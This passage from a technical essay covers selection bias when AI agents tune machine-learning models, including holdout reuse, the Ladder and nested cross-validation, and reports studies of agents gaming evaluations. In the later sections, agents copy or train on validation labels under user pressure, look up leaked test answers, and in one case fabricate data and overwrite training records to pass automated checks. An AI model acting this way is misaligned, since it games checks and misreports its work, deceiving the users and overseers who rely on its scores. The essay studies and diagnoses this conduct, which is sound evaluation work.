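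Applying the union bound to every candidate the agent might have produced would not fix the argument, because the bound would be too loose to be useful. Accuracy on 1,000 rows can take 1,001 values, so there are 1,001⁹⁹ possible score histories before the 100th candidate, and the bound rises to 59 points.

Blum and Hardt describe an attack on a leaderboard with yes-or-no labels. The attacker submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that were at least half right, and takes a majority vote among them on each row. Each of these submissions matches the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines their slight advantages. With 1,000 rows and 1,000 random submissions, the best single submission would score about 55 percent, but the majority vote would score about 71 percent. Both would get 50 percent on new rows. Using the earlier scores in just the final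 submission therefore raises the excess over true accuracy from about 5 points to 21.

Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 determined the public leaderboard. On a leaderboard that worked like Kaggle's, the final file's score was strongly inflated, while its score on the other 8,000 labels stayed at chance. An agent can produce a mild version of this effect without planning an attack if it picks the members of an ensemble by their validation scores and then scores the ensemble on the same rows.

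### Keeping some rows for the end

The simplest remedy is to score only the final candidate on a test set that the search never used. That score has no selection bias, no matter how many candidates the agent tried or how it used their scores. With 1,000 test rows and an accuracy of 80 percent, the 95 percent margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points. If the user then sends the agent back to improve the model, the next final score needs new test rows.

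The user can also make the final choice with a second held-out set. For example, the agent submits its best five candidates, and the user picks the one that scores highest on the new rows. That score is still slightly too high, but picking from five candidates inflates it less than picking from hundreds. With 1,000 rows and five equally good candidates, the excess is about 1.5 points if the candidates' errors are independent and 0.5 if they are correlated at 0.9.

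Either approach leaves less data for the search. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) cites a 2018 study by Lévesque that tuned support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, on 118 datasets. Setting aside a selection set made the final models worse for this reason.

If the run is over and nobody held out any rows, the user can still partly correct the score with the candidates' saved predictions. The user splits the validation rows in half at random, picks the best candidate on one half, scores it on the other, and averages the results over many splits. This removes the bias from picking the top scorer in a fixed list of candidates. It doesn't correct for the agent's use of earlier scores to decide which candidates to write, because those scores were based on both halves.

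### Nested cross-validation

When there are too few rows to set any aside for testing, nested cross-validation can use every row for both model selection and testing. The program splits the data into, say, ten outer parts. For each part, it runs the whole search on the other nine, including any cross-validation within the search, and scores the winner once on the part left out. The ten searches may choose different models, so the average of their scores describes the search procedure, not any one model. The program then runs the search once more on all the data to choose the final model.

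Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, measured the effect of skipping nested cross-validation. They used 13 public datasets and a classifier with only two settings to tune, and chose the settings either once on all the data before running ten-fold cross-validation or again within each fold. Choosing them once gave a lower error rate on all 13 datasets, and the difference was statistically significant on 11. The median difference was 0.2 percentage points. The largest was 1.2, on a breast cancer dataset where the error rate was 26.3 percent when the settings were chosen once and 27.5 percent when they were chosen within each fold.

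Those numbers are small, but Cawley and Talbot point out that differences between competing learning algorithms are often no larger. The bias also doesn't necessarily cancel when two methods are treated the same way. They examined another common shortcut, in which researchers tune the settings on the first five of 100 random splits and use the median values for all 100. When they compared two classifiers, the shortcut favoured one significantly more than the other on 5 of the 13 datasets, and it was the same classifier each time.

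For an AI agent, the main obstacle is time. If one search takes 24 hours, running one for each of the ten outer parts and then the final search takes eleven days of computing, though the searches can run in parallel. The agent also has to start each search without notes from the others, because those notes could contain information about the rows it will be scored on.

### Limiting what each score reveals

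A different approach lets the agent consult the same held-out rows many times but restricts what it learns from them. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) calls this a reusable holdout. The agent can query the held-out rows only through an algorithm called Thresholdout, which compares each model's average score on the training rows with its average on the held-out rows. If the two differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, such as 0.01, Thresholdout returns the training score, and the agent learns only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and subtracts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

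Most answers therefore reveal very little about the held-out labels. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of held-out rows if few of the models overfit. But the guarantee requires an unusually large held-out set. With the constants in their theorem, keeping 100 answers within 5 points of the truth at 95 percent confidence takes about 5.5 million held-out rows, even with a budget of one. A user with less data can still run the algorithm with hand-picked settings, but without that guarantee.

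Flexible models would also use up the budget quickly, since a random forest can score close to 100 percent on its training rows and 80 percent on new ones. Dwork and colleagues note that the first estimate doesn't have to come from the training data. An agent's cross-validation score could be used instead. Thresholdout would then confirm self-reported scores that are about right and use its budget on the ones that aren't.

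Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for contest leaderboards. It stores the best score so far. If a new score is better by at least a fixed step η, the Ladder releases it, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old score. A score between 0 and 1 can improve by η at most about 1/η times, so there are far fewer possible histories, and the union bound applies again. The Ladder's maximum error grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions k, while the error of a leaderboard that returns every score can grow with √k.

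The guarantee is still weak for small datasets. For 100 submissions and 1,000 rows, the theorem gives an error of about 33 points at 95 percent confidence, even with the best choice of η. The Ladder did far better in the simulated attack, where its error was no larger than expected from the best of the same number of random submissions. The tested version sets its own step by requiring each improvement to exceed the standard error of the difference between the two candidates. In a replay of 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, the Ladder changed only a few places in the top ten. That contest had little overfitting to begin with, so the replay mainly shows that the Ladder does little harm to honest contestants.

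The Ladder protects against one participant at a time. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of rows the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. The same should apply to an agent whose parallel workers share what they learn, if each worker has its own Ladder on the same validation set.

### One bit of feedback

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested a stricter version of the Ladder on AI agents. When an agent submits a model, it learns only whether that model beat the best so far. The agents were instances of Claude Opus running in Claude Code, and the eight tasks involved census data, synthetic gene-expression data, film-review sentiment, two image-classification datasets, an image generator, a language model and a reward model (which predicts which of two chatbot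 answers people prefer). The researchers measured true performance on separate holdout data that the agents never saw.

Bertran and colleagues ran each of eight tasks three times with full numerical scores and three times with one-bit feedback. On all eight, the agents with one-bit feedback did as well on the holdout data as those with full scores, or slightly better. Apparently the approaches the agents were choosing between differed enough that a yes or no was sufficient.

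One-bit feedback also makes a useful bound possible. Suppose the agent may submit at most T models, and the run stops after K improvements. The first model always counts as an improvement. The model behind the j-th improvement therefore depends on the validation labels only through the positions of the other j − 1 improvements, which can fall in N(j) = C(T − 1, j − 1) ways. Applying Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound to those possibilities gives a margin of

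ε(j) = √(ln(2N(j)/δ(j))/2n),

where δ(j) is the share of the 5 percent failure probability assigned to the j-th improvement. Bertran and colleagues set T = 50 and K = 7 and divided the 5 percent equally. With 5,000 validation rows, the margin is 2.4 points for the first model, where N = 1, and 4.7 points for the seventh, where N is about 14 million. With 1,000 rows, the seventh would have a margin of 10.5 points.

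When accuracy is far from 50 percent, a sharper inequality gives a narrower margin. The table shows this margin for the final model on the five classification tasks, along with the average excess that the formula from the start of this discussion gives for the best of 50 independent candidates.

| Task | Validation rows | Final accuracy | Margin (points) | Excess, best of 50 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
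| Gene expression | 20,000 | 74.9% | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Census income | 50,000 | 81.9% | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Film reviews | 20,000 | 94.3% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| ImageNet | 25,000 | 66.0% | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 93.9% | 2.5 | 0.8 |

Validation and holdout accuracy differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points, within the margins in every case. Some of the margins for early and late models don't overlap, which shows that the agents made real progress. But every value in the last column is below one point, so these validation sets were large enough to make serious selection bias unlikely from the start. The experiment is weaker evidence about validation sets of a few hundred rows.

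### Reproducing a result from a short description

Bertran and colleagues also limited the information passed on from the search. An agent that saw full numerical scores searched for up to several hundred steps. For each new best model, a second agent read the record of the search and summarised the approach in at most 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A third agent then trained a model using only this summary, the training data and some starter code, with no access to the validation data or the first agent's code.

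If the original score depended on quirks of the validation set, the third agent shouldn't be able to match it, because a 32-token summary can't carry much information about thousands of labels. It matched the original at 38 of 41 checkpoints. Two of the failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10, and the pass rates were the same with 64 tokens. The summaries helped, since agents given a blank summary on the six tasks where the team tried this only reached about the level of the first agent's first model.

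A "match" meant a validation result no more than 5 percent worse than the original in relative terms. For a model with 94 percent accuracy, that allows a drop to 89.3 percent. The test can therefore miss a score inflated by one to three points, the usual size of selection bias on a thousand rows or more. The new model's own score is perhaps more useful than the pass-or-fail result, because the validation labels could influence that model only through the summary. Bertran and colleagues also give a formal bound for this score, but call it loose. For a 32-token summary, an assumed vocabulary of 100,000 and 5,000 rows, the margin is about 20 points.

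The reproduction test works better for detecting severe overfitting. To produce it, the team gave agents the labelled validation examples and told them to maximise validation performance above all else. For several tasks, they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. The agents trained on the validation examples, and at 38 of 102 checkpoints the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the holdout result. With summaries of up to 128 tokens, the reproduction failed at all 38 and at 6 of the other 64.

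The test caught every overfitted checkpoint, with a false-alarm rate of 9 percent. In ordinary use, a failed reproduction would be less conclusive than these numbers suggest. If only one checkpoint in twenty were overfitted and the error rates stayed the same, about 64 percent of the alarms would be false. The 38 successes are also not all independent, because several checkpoints came from the same run. A failed reproduction is a good reason to look at the code, but it may only mean that the summary left out an important detail.

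Both methods assume that the agent has no other source of information about the validation data. A language model that memorised the validation labels during its own training would bypass both the one-bit feedback and the short summary. A pretrained model that the agent downloads would do the same if its training data included the validation rows, so the team banned pretrained models on ImageNet. The team argues that memorisation was unlikely because the agents improved gradually and reproductions got worse when the summaries were very short. In the language-modelling task, performance held up with 16-token summaries and dropped sharply with 8-token ones.

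These arguments are reasonable but not decisive, as Bertran and colleagues acknowledge, because most of the datasets are old and public. The gene-expression data is the best counterexample because the team generated it themselves, and it gave the same results as the other datasets. The bound also requires that T and K be fixed before the run and that the validation rows be a random sample of the cases the model will be used on. A leaking column or a population that changes over time can make the score wrong by any amount without violating the bound.

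### Where selection has done harm

Kaggle competitors have reused the same leaderboards for years, with less overfitting than worst-case theory allows. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle contests and, according to Bertran and colleagues' summary, found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Chan and colleagues found some overfitted submissions among the contests in MLE-bench, which is compatible with the earlier result because overfitting can be rare across contests but serious in the few where it occurs.

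One explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that if contestants only check whether their latest submission is well above their previous best, they are using the leaderboard much as the Ladder would. Similar submissions also have correlated errors, which reduces the excess. Neither explanation guarantees the same result for an agent that reads every digit of hundreds of scores. Researchers still dispute how much of the validation-test gap in agents comes from overfitting and how much from noise.

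Schneider and colleagues found more trouble in automated searches over hyperparameters, the settings of a learning algorithm chosen before training. They distinguish between a score that is too high and a choice that is bad. They call the second problem overtuning, which happens when the search replaces a model with one that looks better on the validation data but does worse on new data. For example, suppose the first setting has a test error of 20 percent, the search then finds one with 16 percent, and it ends on one with 17 percent. It has lost 1 of the 4 points it gained, a relative overtuning of 0.25. If it had ended at 21 percent, the relative overtuning would have been 1.25, and the user would have done better to keep the first setting.

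The team reanalysed search records from seven earlier studies. About 60 percent of the runs had no overtuning, and 70 percent had a relative overtuning below 0.1. In about 10 percent it was above 1, which means the whole search had made the model worse. These percentages exclude the 38.5 percent of runs where the search never improved the test score by more than 0.001, because relative overtuning is unstable for those runs. One study had almost no overtuning, while two had it in more than half of their runs.

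Dataset size explains part of the difference from the agents' results. Schneider and colleagues examined 14,400 searches of 500 settings each, on datasets of 500, 1,000 or 5,000 rows. Using 5,000 rows instead of 500 roughly halved the odds of overtuning. Replacing a single validation set with five-fold cross-validation repeated five times cut the odds by nearly 40 percent, but it required training each candidate 25 times. The choice of model mattered even more, with odds about five times higher for CatBoost, a flexible method based on decision trees, than for a simple linear model.

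In the smallest datasets, a single validation set had only 100 rows. For these datasets, the team's fitted statistical model estimates a gap between validation and test accuracy of about 3 percentage points for the linear model and 5 for CatBoost. Assuming 80 percent accuracy, the formula for the best of 500 candidates gives a gap of 12 points if the candidates' errors are independent and 3.8 if they are correlated at 0.9. The comparison is rough, partly because the team retrained the chosen model on all 500 rows before testing it, but it suggests that a high correlation is the more realistic assumption.

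Longer searches increased the risk of overtuning, although the effect levelled off. Cawley and Talbot found the same problem in a simulation with 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 rows each. As the search adjusted the settings, the average cross-validation error kept falling, while the true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose. Schneider and colleagues tested an early-stopping rule, but it reduced overtuning only slightly. One likely reason is that they could test it only with five-fold cross-validation, where there was less overtuning to remove. For an agent working with a few hundred rows, repeating cross-validation is probably a better use of computing time than trying another hundred candidates.

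### Choosing the best run by its test score

Selection can also happen after the agent has finished, when someone decides which run to report. This happened in the first version of *FML-bench*, a benchmark that asks agents to improve methods for eight machine-learning research problems. Zou, Lam and colleagues (2025) ran each agent three times on each problem, with up to 100 steps per run. They report selecting the best of the three results "based on the target metric computed on the test set". The main results table therefore contains selected scores, and the test set served as a validation set, as it did in the two research agents that Luo and colleagues examined.

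The best of three independent runs scores on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. If an agent's results have a standard deviation of 2 points across runs, the best of three is about 1.7 points higher than a user should expect from a single run. Some of that difference may come from one run producing a better method than the others, but the test score alone can't distinguish a better method from a luckier one.

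The comparison is unfair even though every agent gets three tries, because selection favours agents whose results vary more. If two agents have the same average, one whose results vary by 5 points gains about 4.2 points from selection, while one whose results vary by 1 point gains about 0.8. This could affect the benchmark's main conclusion, that agents exploring many different ideas outperform those refining a single one, because broad exploration may well produce more variable results. Some differences in the table are far too large to explain this way, such as 78 percent against 23 percent on one problem, but others are no more than a point or two.

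Zou and colleagues disclosed the procedure, so readers can allow for it. The team could have avoided the problem by choosing the run by its validation score and reporting that run's test score, or by reporting the mean and spread of all three runs. An agent's user can ask for the same information: how many runs there were, how many candidates were scored in each, and which data was used to pick the winner.

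## Agents that raise the score without improving the model

Selection bias seldom adds more than a few points to the score on a validation set of reasonable size. An agent can add far more through score exploitation, which means raising the measured score with a shortcut that doesn't improve the model on new data. The crudest shortcut is to copy the validation labels into the predictions, which gives 100 percent accuracy.

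### A mistake, a loose objective or a broken rule

The same impossible score can have different causes. The Chatbot Arena script that printed a log loss of 0.0 contained an honest mistake, because its author treated text labels as numbers. If an agent is told only to raise the accuracy on a file whose labels it can read, and it copies them, it is optimising a badly specified objective. If the instructions forbid using the labels and the agent's code uses them anyway, the agent has broken a rule.

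The final number isn't enough to distinguish these cases, but other evidence often is. The exact instructions matter most, because an agent can't break a rule it never received. The code shows what the script did with the labels, and the run log may show whether the agent knew it was taking a shortcut. Adding the missing rule and running the agent again also helps. If the shortcut disappears, the original objective was probably too loose. If it remains, the agent either ignored the rule or didn't notice that its code broke it. The log may not show which, because an agent's stated reasons may not be the real cause of what it did.

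Reviewers can reject a score computed from copied labels without knowing whether the agent meant to cheat, because the score contains no information about the model. The reason for the copying does affect what to do next. A better prompt can fix a loosely worded objective, but if the agent broke a clear rule, that is a reason to check the rest of its work more closely.

For this reason, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) use "evaluation gaming" as an umbrella term in *Automating ML for Science*. In their pilot, an agent received the original paper, code and data for each of 12 scientific tasks and tried to improve the reported result. They found severe gaming in five tasks. The agent scored only a favourable part of the test set, tuned on test data, changed the evaluation script or wrote the final outputs into the code. The released code often had no clear metric or fixed data split, so some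 of the gaming was probably due to a loosely defined objective.

For the main study, the team repaired the tasks, kept the test data away from the agents and had a separate agent do the grading. Its auditors then flagged no runs on any of 25 tasks. The team made all these changes at once, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

### A user who keeps asking for more

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Public Score*, studied what happens when an agent can see the labels and a user keeps asking for a higher score. In their pilot, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote scripts to classify people's incomes from census data. The agent had 600 training rows and 200 "public" rows with labels, and the team kept another 200 rows private. After each round, a simulated user reported the accuracy on the public rows and asked the agent to raise it, with a stated target of 95 percent.

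All 10 runs reached 100 percent on the public rows, while average accuracy on the private rows stayed near 81 percent. On average, GPT-5.4 first used the labels in round 1.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in round 3.6. The target of 95 percent may have contributed, because a script that didn't use the labels had practically no chance of reaching it. With 200 rows and a true accuracy of 81 percent, the standard error is only 2.8 points.

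One of GPT-5.4's scripts suggests why the private accuracy didn't collapse. The script trains a reasonable model, then checks whether the file it has to make predictions for contains a label column. If it does, the script returns those labels. Otherwise, it returns the model's predictions.

The full benchmark, AgentPressureBench, has 34 tasks adapted mostly from Kaggle contests, covering tables, text and images. In each round the agent edits a small code repository and receives a public score, while a hidden evaluator records a private score. A run lasts up to 30 rounds but stops early if the public score is perfect. The team ran 13 language models three times on every task, for a total of 1,326 runs.

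Chen and colleagues found exploitation in 403 runs, or 30 percent. (Their conclusion gives 462, but 403 fits the rates they report for each model family.) Exploitation occurred on all 34 tasks and with every model except Llama 3.3 70B.

| | Four GPT models | Five Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with exploitation | 61.0% | 27.3% |
| Average round of the first exploit | 10.2 | 12.0 |
| Exploiting rounds that used the main method | 94.1% (copying labels) | 70.8% (training on labels) |
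| Exploiting runs that ended with a perfect public score | 93.2% | 66.9% |

By subtraction, the Llama and DeepSeek models account for only about 15 exploiting runs out of 408.

Training on the public labels is harder to notice than copying them. The model may improve slightly because it has more data, but its score on those rows is now a training score.

### Do stronger models exploit more?

More capable models used exploits more often in this experiment. Chen and colleagues ranked the models by their private scores on each task, averaged the ranks as a measure of capability, and compared this with how often each model used exploits. The Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after thirty.

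The 0.77 correlation is the highest at any round, so it has a slight selection bias, and 0.72 is the safer figure. Both come from only 13 models in four families. Much of the correlation may just reflect the difference between the GPT and Claude models, which are strong and exploit often, and the others, which are weaker and rarely exploit.

Exploitation also partly affects the measure of capability. A run that reaches a perfect public score in round 3 ends there and cannot improve its private score further. GPT-5.4 exploited in 97.1 percent of its runs and had an average private rank of only 0.58, where 1 means best on every task. Early stopping would weaken the measured correlation, so the underlying correlation could be stronger than 0.72.

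### Pressure and prohibition

Two follow-up experiments used four of the strongest exploiters on three tasks, with one run for each combination, so every percentage is out of 12 runs.

| Tone of the user's messages | Exploited by round 5 | Average round of the first exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 25.0% | 19.67 |
| Firm | 58.3% | 8.17 |
| Insistent (the default) | 75.0% | 4.08 |
| Abusive | 41.7% | 12.17 |

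The first exploit came more than 15 rounds earlier under insistent messages than under mild ones. By round 5, exploits had appeared in 3 of 12 runs with mild messages and 9 of 12 with insistent ones. If tone had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur about 4 percent of the time. Exploits came later under abusive messages than under insistent ones, so exploitation doesn't simply increase with pressure. Politeness is not much of a safeguard, since a quarter of the runs with friendly encouragement had an exploit within five rounds.

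The wording of the rules had a larger effect. The default prompt disclosed that the public file contained labels and didn't forbid using them, and all 12 runs exploited them. When the prompt described the public rows as held-out data, to be used "for evaluation rather than training or tuning", nine runs still did. When it explicitly banned using the labels for training, tuning, calibration or direct prediction, only one run in 12 did, or 8.3 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for that rate is 0.2 to 38 percent, so the ban clearly helps, but its failure rate is very uncertain.

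In one run with the held-out wording, Claude Opus 4.6 had to locate characters in images of old Japanese documents. It reread the prompt, concluded that it shouldn't train on the labels, and then copied them into its submission. Its public score was 1.00 and its private score was 0.01. The rule was loose enough to allow this because, read literally, it prohibited only training and tuning on the labels.

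With the explicit ban in place, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed a similar shortcut on a Russian text task, then reread the instruction and dropped the idea. Its public and private accuracy were both 0.97.

In most of the 403 runs, therefore, agents were optimising a badly specified objective, and no explicit rule forbade what they did. They still bear some blame, because the prompt also mentioned a hidden private score, which was a fair hint about what the user wanted. People writing task descriptions should state the rule and name the forbidden uses, which is also the lesson of LeakBench, where one added sentence removed the leaking features from every September run.

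### How reliable is the count?

GPT-5 mini screened every round, and GPT-5.4 judged the ones it flagged. To check GPT-5.4, four people labelled a random sample of 216 rounds. GPT-5.4 agreed with the human majority on 197 of the 214 rounds in the comparison, or 92.1 percent. It missed 15 cases of exploitation and raised two false alarms, so the true number of exploiting runs is probably above 403. The check didn't cover GPT-5 mini's screening, and any round that GPT-5 mini wrongly passed never reached GPT-5.4.

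People didn't always agree with one another either. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.754, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The definition of exploitation, on the other hand, may inflate the count. In 9.6 percent of the exploiting rounds, the code tuned its settings or thresholds on the public labels. This causes selection bias, but it is an ordinary use of validation data that most practitioners wouldn't call cheating, and the judge's instructions in the pilot explicitly allowed it. Some of these rounds also involved copying or training on the labels, so a narrower definition would probably lower the number of exploiting runs only slightly.

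The exposed labels are realistic, because any agent that computes its own validation score can read the validation labels and could copy them. The simulated user is less typical. Most people would ask some questions before demanding a higher score for the thirtieth time, and many would distrust a score of 100 percent. But an automated search such as AIDE also responds to little except the score, and it may run with nobody watching.

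### Broken rules with a higher hidden score

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) tested newer models under written rules and without a user pressing for better results. Their agents improved a program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. The training file had 100,000 flights from 2005, and a labelled evaluation file had 100,000 from 2006. The final score came from a million other 2006 flights that no agent saw. The rules required the program to train on the training file and to compute any statistics only from that data.

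A September 2026 experiment tested three agents with two open-weight models, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, running each combination 52 times. Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules, either by training on the evaluation labels or by computing features from the batch of flights being scored. The seven highest scores all came from these ten runs. The best AUROC was 0.829 across all runs and 0.770 among those that followed the rules. The program the agents started from scored 0.715.

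The runs that trained on the evaluation labels scored between 0.786 and 0.829 on the hidden flights, so a hidden test set alone would have ranked them as the best work. The evaluation file contained labelled flights from the same year as the hidden ones, and training on it did make the models better at predicting unseen flights from that year. By the definition used here, this isn't score exploitation. It still broke the rules, and it makes comparisons with the runs that followed them unfair. A user who wants the most accurate model might sensibly allow training on the evaluation file too, but would then need other data to measure the model's accuracy.

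Even a breach rate of 3.2 percent matters when someone keeps only the best of several runs. A random batch of ten of these runs has about a one in five chance of including at least one of the seven top scorers, and one of those would then be selected. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka judged compliance entirely from the delivered code and make no claim about the agents' intent.

### When the real experiment fails

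Agents sometimes invent a result after failing to get a real one. *DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) gave agents 48 published research projects, each with a paper, code, data and a baseline score to beat. Research code is often hard to run, and the benchmark keeps that difficulty by design.

The team tested two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each with two kinds of surrounding software. One, Modular, is a general-purpose design adapted from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The other, ARG, is the team's own and searches a tree of solutions. The table shows the share of runs that the team's checks flagged for specification gaming, the team's term for meeting the measured target by illegitimate means.

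| | Four 6-hour runs per task | Two 12-hour runs per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, Modular | 33.3% | 47.9% |
| GPT-5, Modular | 10.9% | 9.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, ARG | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5, ARG | 0% | 0% |

One example is a run in which Claude Sonnet 4 had to predict a property of molecules with an average error below 0.065. For more than four hours the agent tried to make the required model work, but packages were missing, data had the wrong shape and training timed out. It wrote simpler versions, which also timed out. Eventually the computer couldn't even load PyTorch, the standard library for neural networks.

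The agent then wrote a script that generated random inputs and random target values centred on 0.065, the baseline error the agent was supposed to beat. The script reported an error of 0.0264, and the agent presented this as a large improvement. Even on this invented data, the model did worse than a constant guess. The targets had a standard deviation of 0.02, so guessing 0.065 every time would have given an average error of about 0.016.

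The script also overwrote the training records that the automatic checks inspect and padded the saved model with random numbers to make the file larger. This is hard to explain as an honest mistake, because such code serves only to pass the checks. The code doesn't establish what caused the behaviour, and Moukpe and colleagues avoid attributing it to frustration or time pressure.

In 23 of the 45 flagged runs that were classified, the agent had replaced the real data with invented data. In 15 it had substituted a trivial model for the required one, and in 12 the code returned a fixed number as the metric. A run could have several labels. Repeated technical failures preceded the gaming in 89 percent of cases. That fits what happened in the molecule run, but the paper gives no comparable figure for honest runs, in many of which the agent presumably struggled with the same code.

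The team didn't measure how often its checks miss gaming or flag honest work, so all these rates are uncertain. The zeros for ARG are especially uncertain. On one task that uses a well-known dataset of handwritten digits, GPT-5 with ARG improved on the baseline by an average of 30.7 percent in its 12-hour runs, while every other combination gained less than 1 percent. If the metric is accuracy, as it usually is for this dataset, a gain that large requires a baseline below 77 percent, and published models normally exceed 95 percent. A scoring error or an undetected shortcut seems more likely than a real improvement.

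### Reading the code behind record results

People can check more carefully by reading the winning solutions. Hambardzumyan and colleagues did this after running their agent, AIRA2, on *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 20 tasks from machine-learning papers, each with the best published score. AIRA2 beat that score on 11 tasks. The audit found no problem with six of these wins and raised concerns about the other five.

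The most serious case involved a set of questions about financial reports. The agent obtained a public copy of the dataset, extracted the test answers and looked up each question, using its trained model only when it found no match. It scored a perfect 1.0, against a published best of 0.78. The other three runs did not beat the published score, and the reported averages imply that their mean was about 0.56. Looking up the answers therefore made an agent that was well short of the record appear to have solved the task.

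On a language-understanding task, the agent added public data from the original dataset's validation split to its training set. AIRS-Bench uses that split as its test set, so the score is unusable whether or not the agent knew this. It could have been an honest mistake, since an agent could not tell from the split's name that it contained test rows.

On a programming task, the agent started from a pretrained coding model that had probably seen the benchmark's problems during training. Such contamination is hard to confirm from outside, and the size of its effect is unknown.

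The other two concerns are much milder. In both cases, the agent chose language models that other researchers had already trained on nearly the same kind of problem. Hambardzumyan and colleagues don't consider this explicit leakage, but they object that the performance comes mostly from choosing the right model and not from a better method. That is a fair objection to a research claim, but it hardly matters to a user who only wants accurate predictions, because the advantage should carry over to new data. By that user's standard, eight of the 11 results are sound.

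The benchmark's rules support treating these cases differently. In their own tests, Lupidi and colleagues let agents use the internet and pretrained models but removed the test labels from the agent's copy of the data. Choosing a strong pretrained model is consistent with this setup, but retrieving the labels from elsewhere defeats the purpose of removing them, even without an explicit ban.

The six clean results came from four tasks predicting molecular properties, one forecasting ride-share demand and one identifying what a pronoun refers to. Most used models trained from scratch, which leaves fewer ways for test answers to leak into the model. The audit also found questionable choices on tasks where AIRA2 didn't beat the record, so a modest score doesn't prove that the methods were clean. In a reading-comprehension task, for example, AIRA2 used a model already trained on a larger version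 of the same dataset and still fell short of the record.

### Warning signs

A perfect score is the easiest sign of exploitation to spot. In AgentPressureBench, about 84 percent of the exploiting GPT and Claude runs ended with one. A perfect score is weaker evidence when the validation set is tiny. A model with 97 percent accuracy gets all 30 rows right about 40 percent of the time, but almost never gets all 1,000 right. A third of the exploiting Claude runs never reached a perfect score, so a user can't rely on that sign alone.

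A sudden jump in the score is a reason to compare the code before and after it. Suppose that on 100 of 1,000 validation rows, one version is right and the other is wrong. The standard error of the difference between their accuracies is then about one point, so a rise of five points is very unlikely to be noise. It could come from a real improvement, such as switching to a pretrained model, but the leaking Spaceship Titanic script also gained almost five points in one step. The first place to look is the code that loads, splits and scores the data.

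If the public score rises while the private one stays flat or falls, the improvement isn't real, whether the cause is exploitation, leakage or selection. The size of the gap doesn't reliably show how bad the behaviour was. Copying labels gave a public score of 1.00 on both the Japanese and the Russian task, but the private score was 0.00 on the Japanese task and 0.97 on the Russian one, because simple rules solve most of the Russian task. The pattern may also not appear at all. In the flight experiment, the runs that trained on the evaluation labels also had the best hidden scores, and Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka identified them by tracing where those labels went in every delivered program.

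## Grading with labels the agent cannot see

Even an agent that breaks no rules can miss its best candidate if it chooses by its own validation score. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues measured this effect in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* by running four search agents on the 22 competitions of MLE-bench Lite. The agents normally use the validation score both to guide the search and to pick the final candidate. When the researchers kept the same searches but picked the final candidate by its test score, the share of runs that won a medal rose by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the agent.

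They also let the test score guide the search itself. Compared with the normal procedure, this added 9.4 points for an agent using Monte Carlo tree search, 12.4 for an evolutionary one, and 15 and 16.6 for two greedy ones. Using the test score only to make the final choice did at least as well for the tree-search and evolutionary agents, and recovered more than 60 percent of the gain for the greedy ones. So the searches had often found better candidates that the agents failed to pick.

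These gains overstate what a better way of choosing could achieve. Choosing by test score favours candidates that were lucky on the test rows, and the same rows then determine the medal. If 50 candidates each had a true accuracy of 80 percent and their errors were correlated at 0.9, the best score on 1,000 test rows would average about 80.9 percent. The extra 0.9 points are enough to win a medal in a close contest.

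Toledo and colleagues also took the three candidates with the best validation scores and counted only the one that did best on the test set, which gained about 10 points. This method has the same upward bias, but it suggests a practical arrangement in which the agent nominates candidates and an independent grader chooses among them using labels the agent has never seen. The grader can also score candidates during the search.

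### Fixing the splits

The user splits the labelled rows once, before the agent starts. With 10,000 rows, a reasonable split is 7,000 for training, 1,000 for a search set that scores every candidate, 1,000 for a selection set that picks the winner and 1,000 for a final test. The split should match the intended use, so all of one patient's records belong in the same part, and a forecasting model needs hidden rows from later dates.

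A fixed split prevents the agent from discarding awkward rows or redrawing the validation set until it gets an easy one. It also makes the scores of different candidates comparable.

The order of the rows can reveal the answers even after the labels are removed. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) lists predictable ordering and predictable random seeds among the ways agents get hidden information. If a file lists all the fraudulent payments first and the hidden rows keep their original row numbers, a low number means fraud. Shuffling the rows and giving them new identifiers prevents this and takes almost no work.

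The main drawback of hidden labels is that they leave the agent less data to train on. The agent in this example trains on 7,000 rows and never gets the other 3,000. The hidden sets also have to be large enough to tell candidates apart. Suppose that on 10 percent of rows, exactly one of two candidates is right. For a one-percentage-point difference in accuracy to be twice its standard error, the set needs about 4,000 rows. A three-point difference needs about 440.

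Small datasets don't have enough labelled rows to hide for a precise score. Hiding a tenth of 500 labelled rows gives the grader 50, and an accuracy of 80 percent measured on 50 rows has a standard error of 5.7 points. The grader can run cross-validation itself instead, but then it has to train every candidate several times.

### Hiding the labels, and sometimes the inputs

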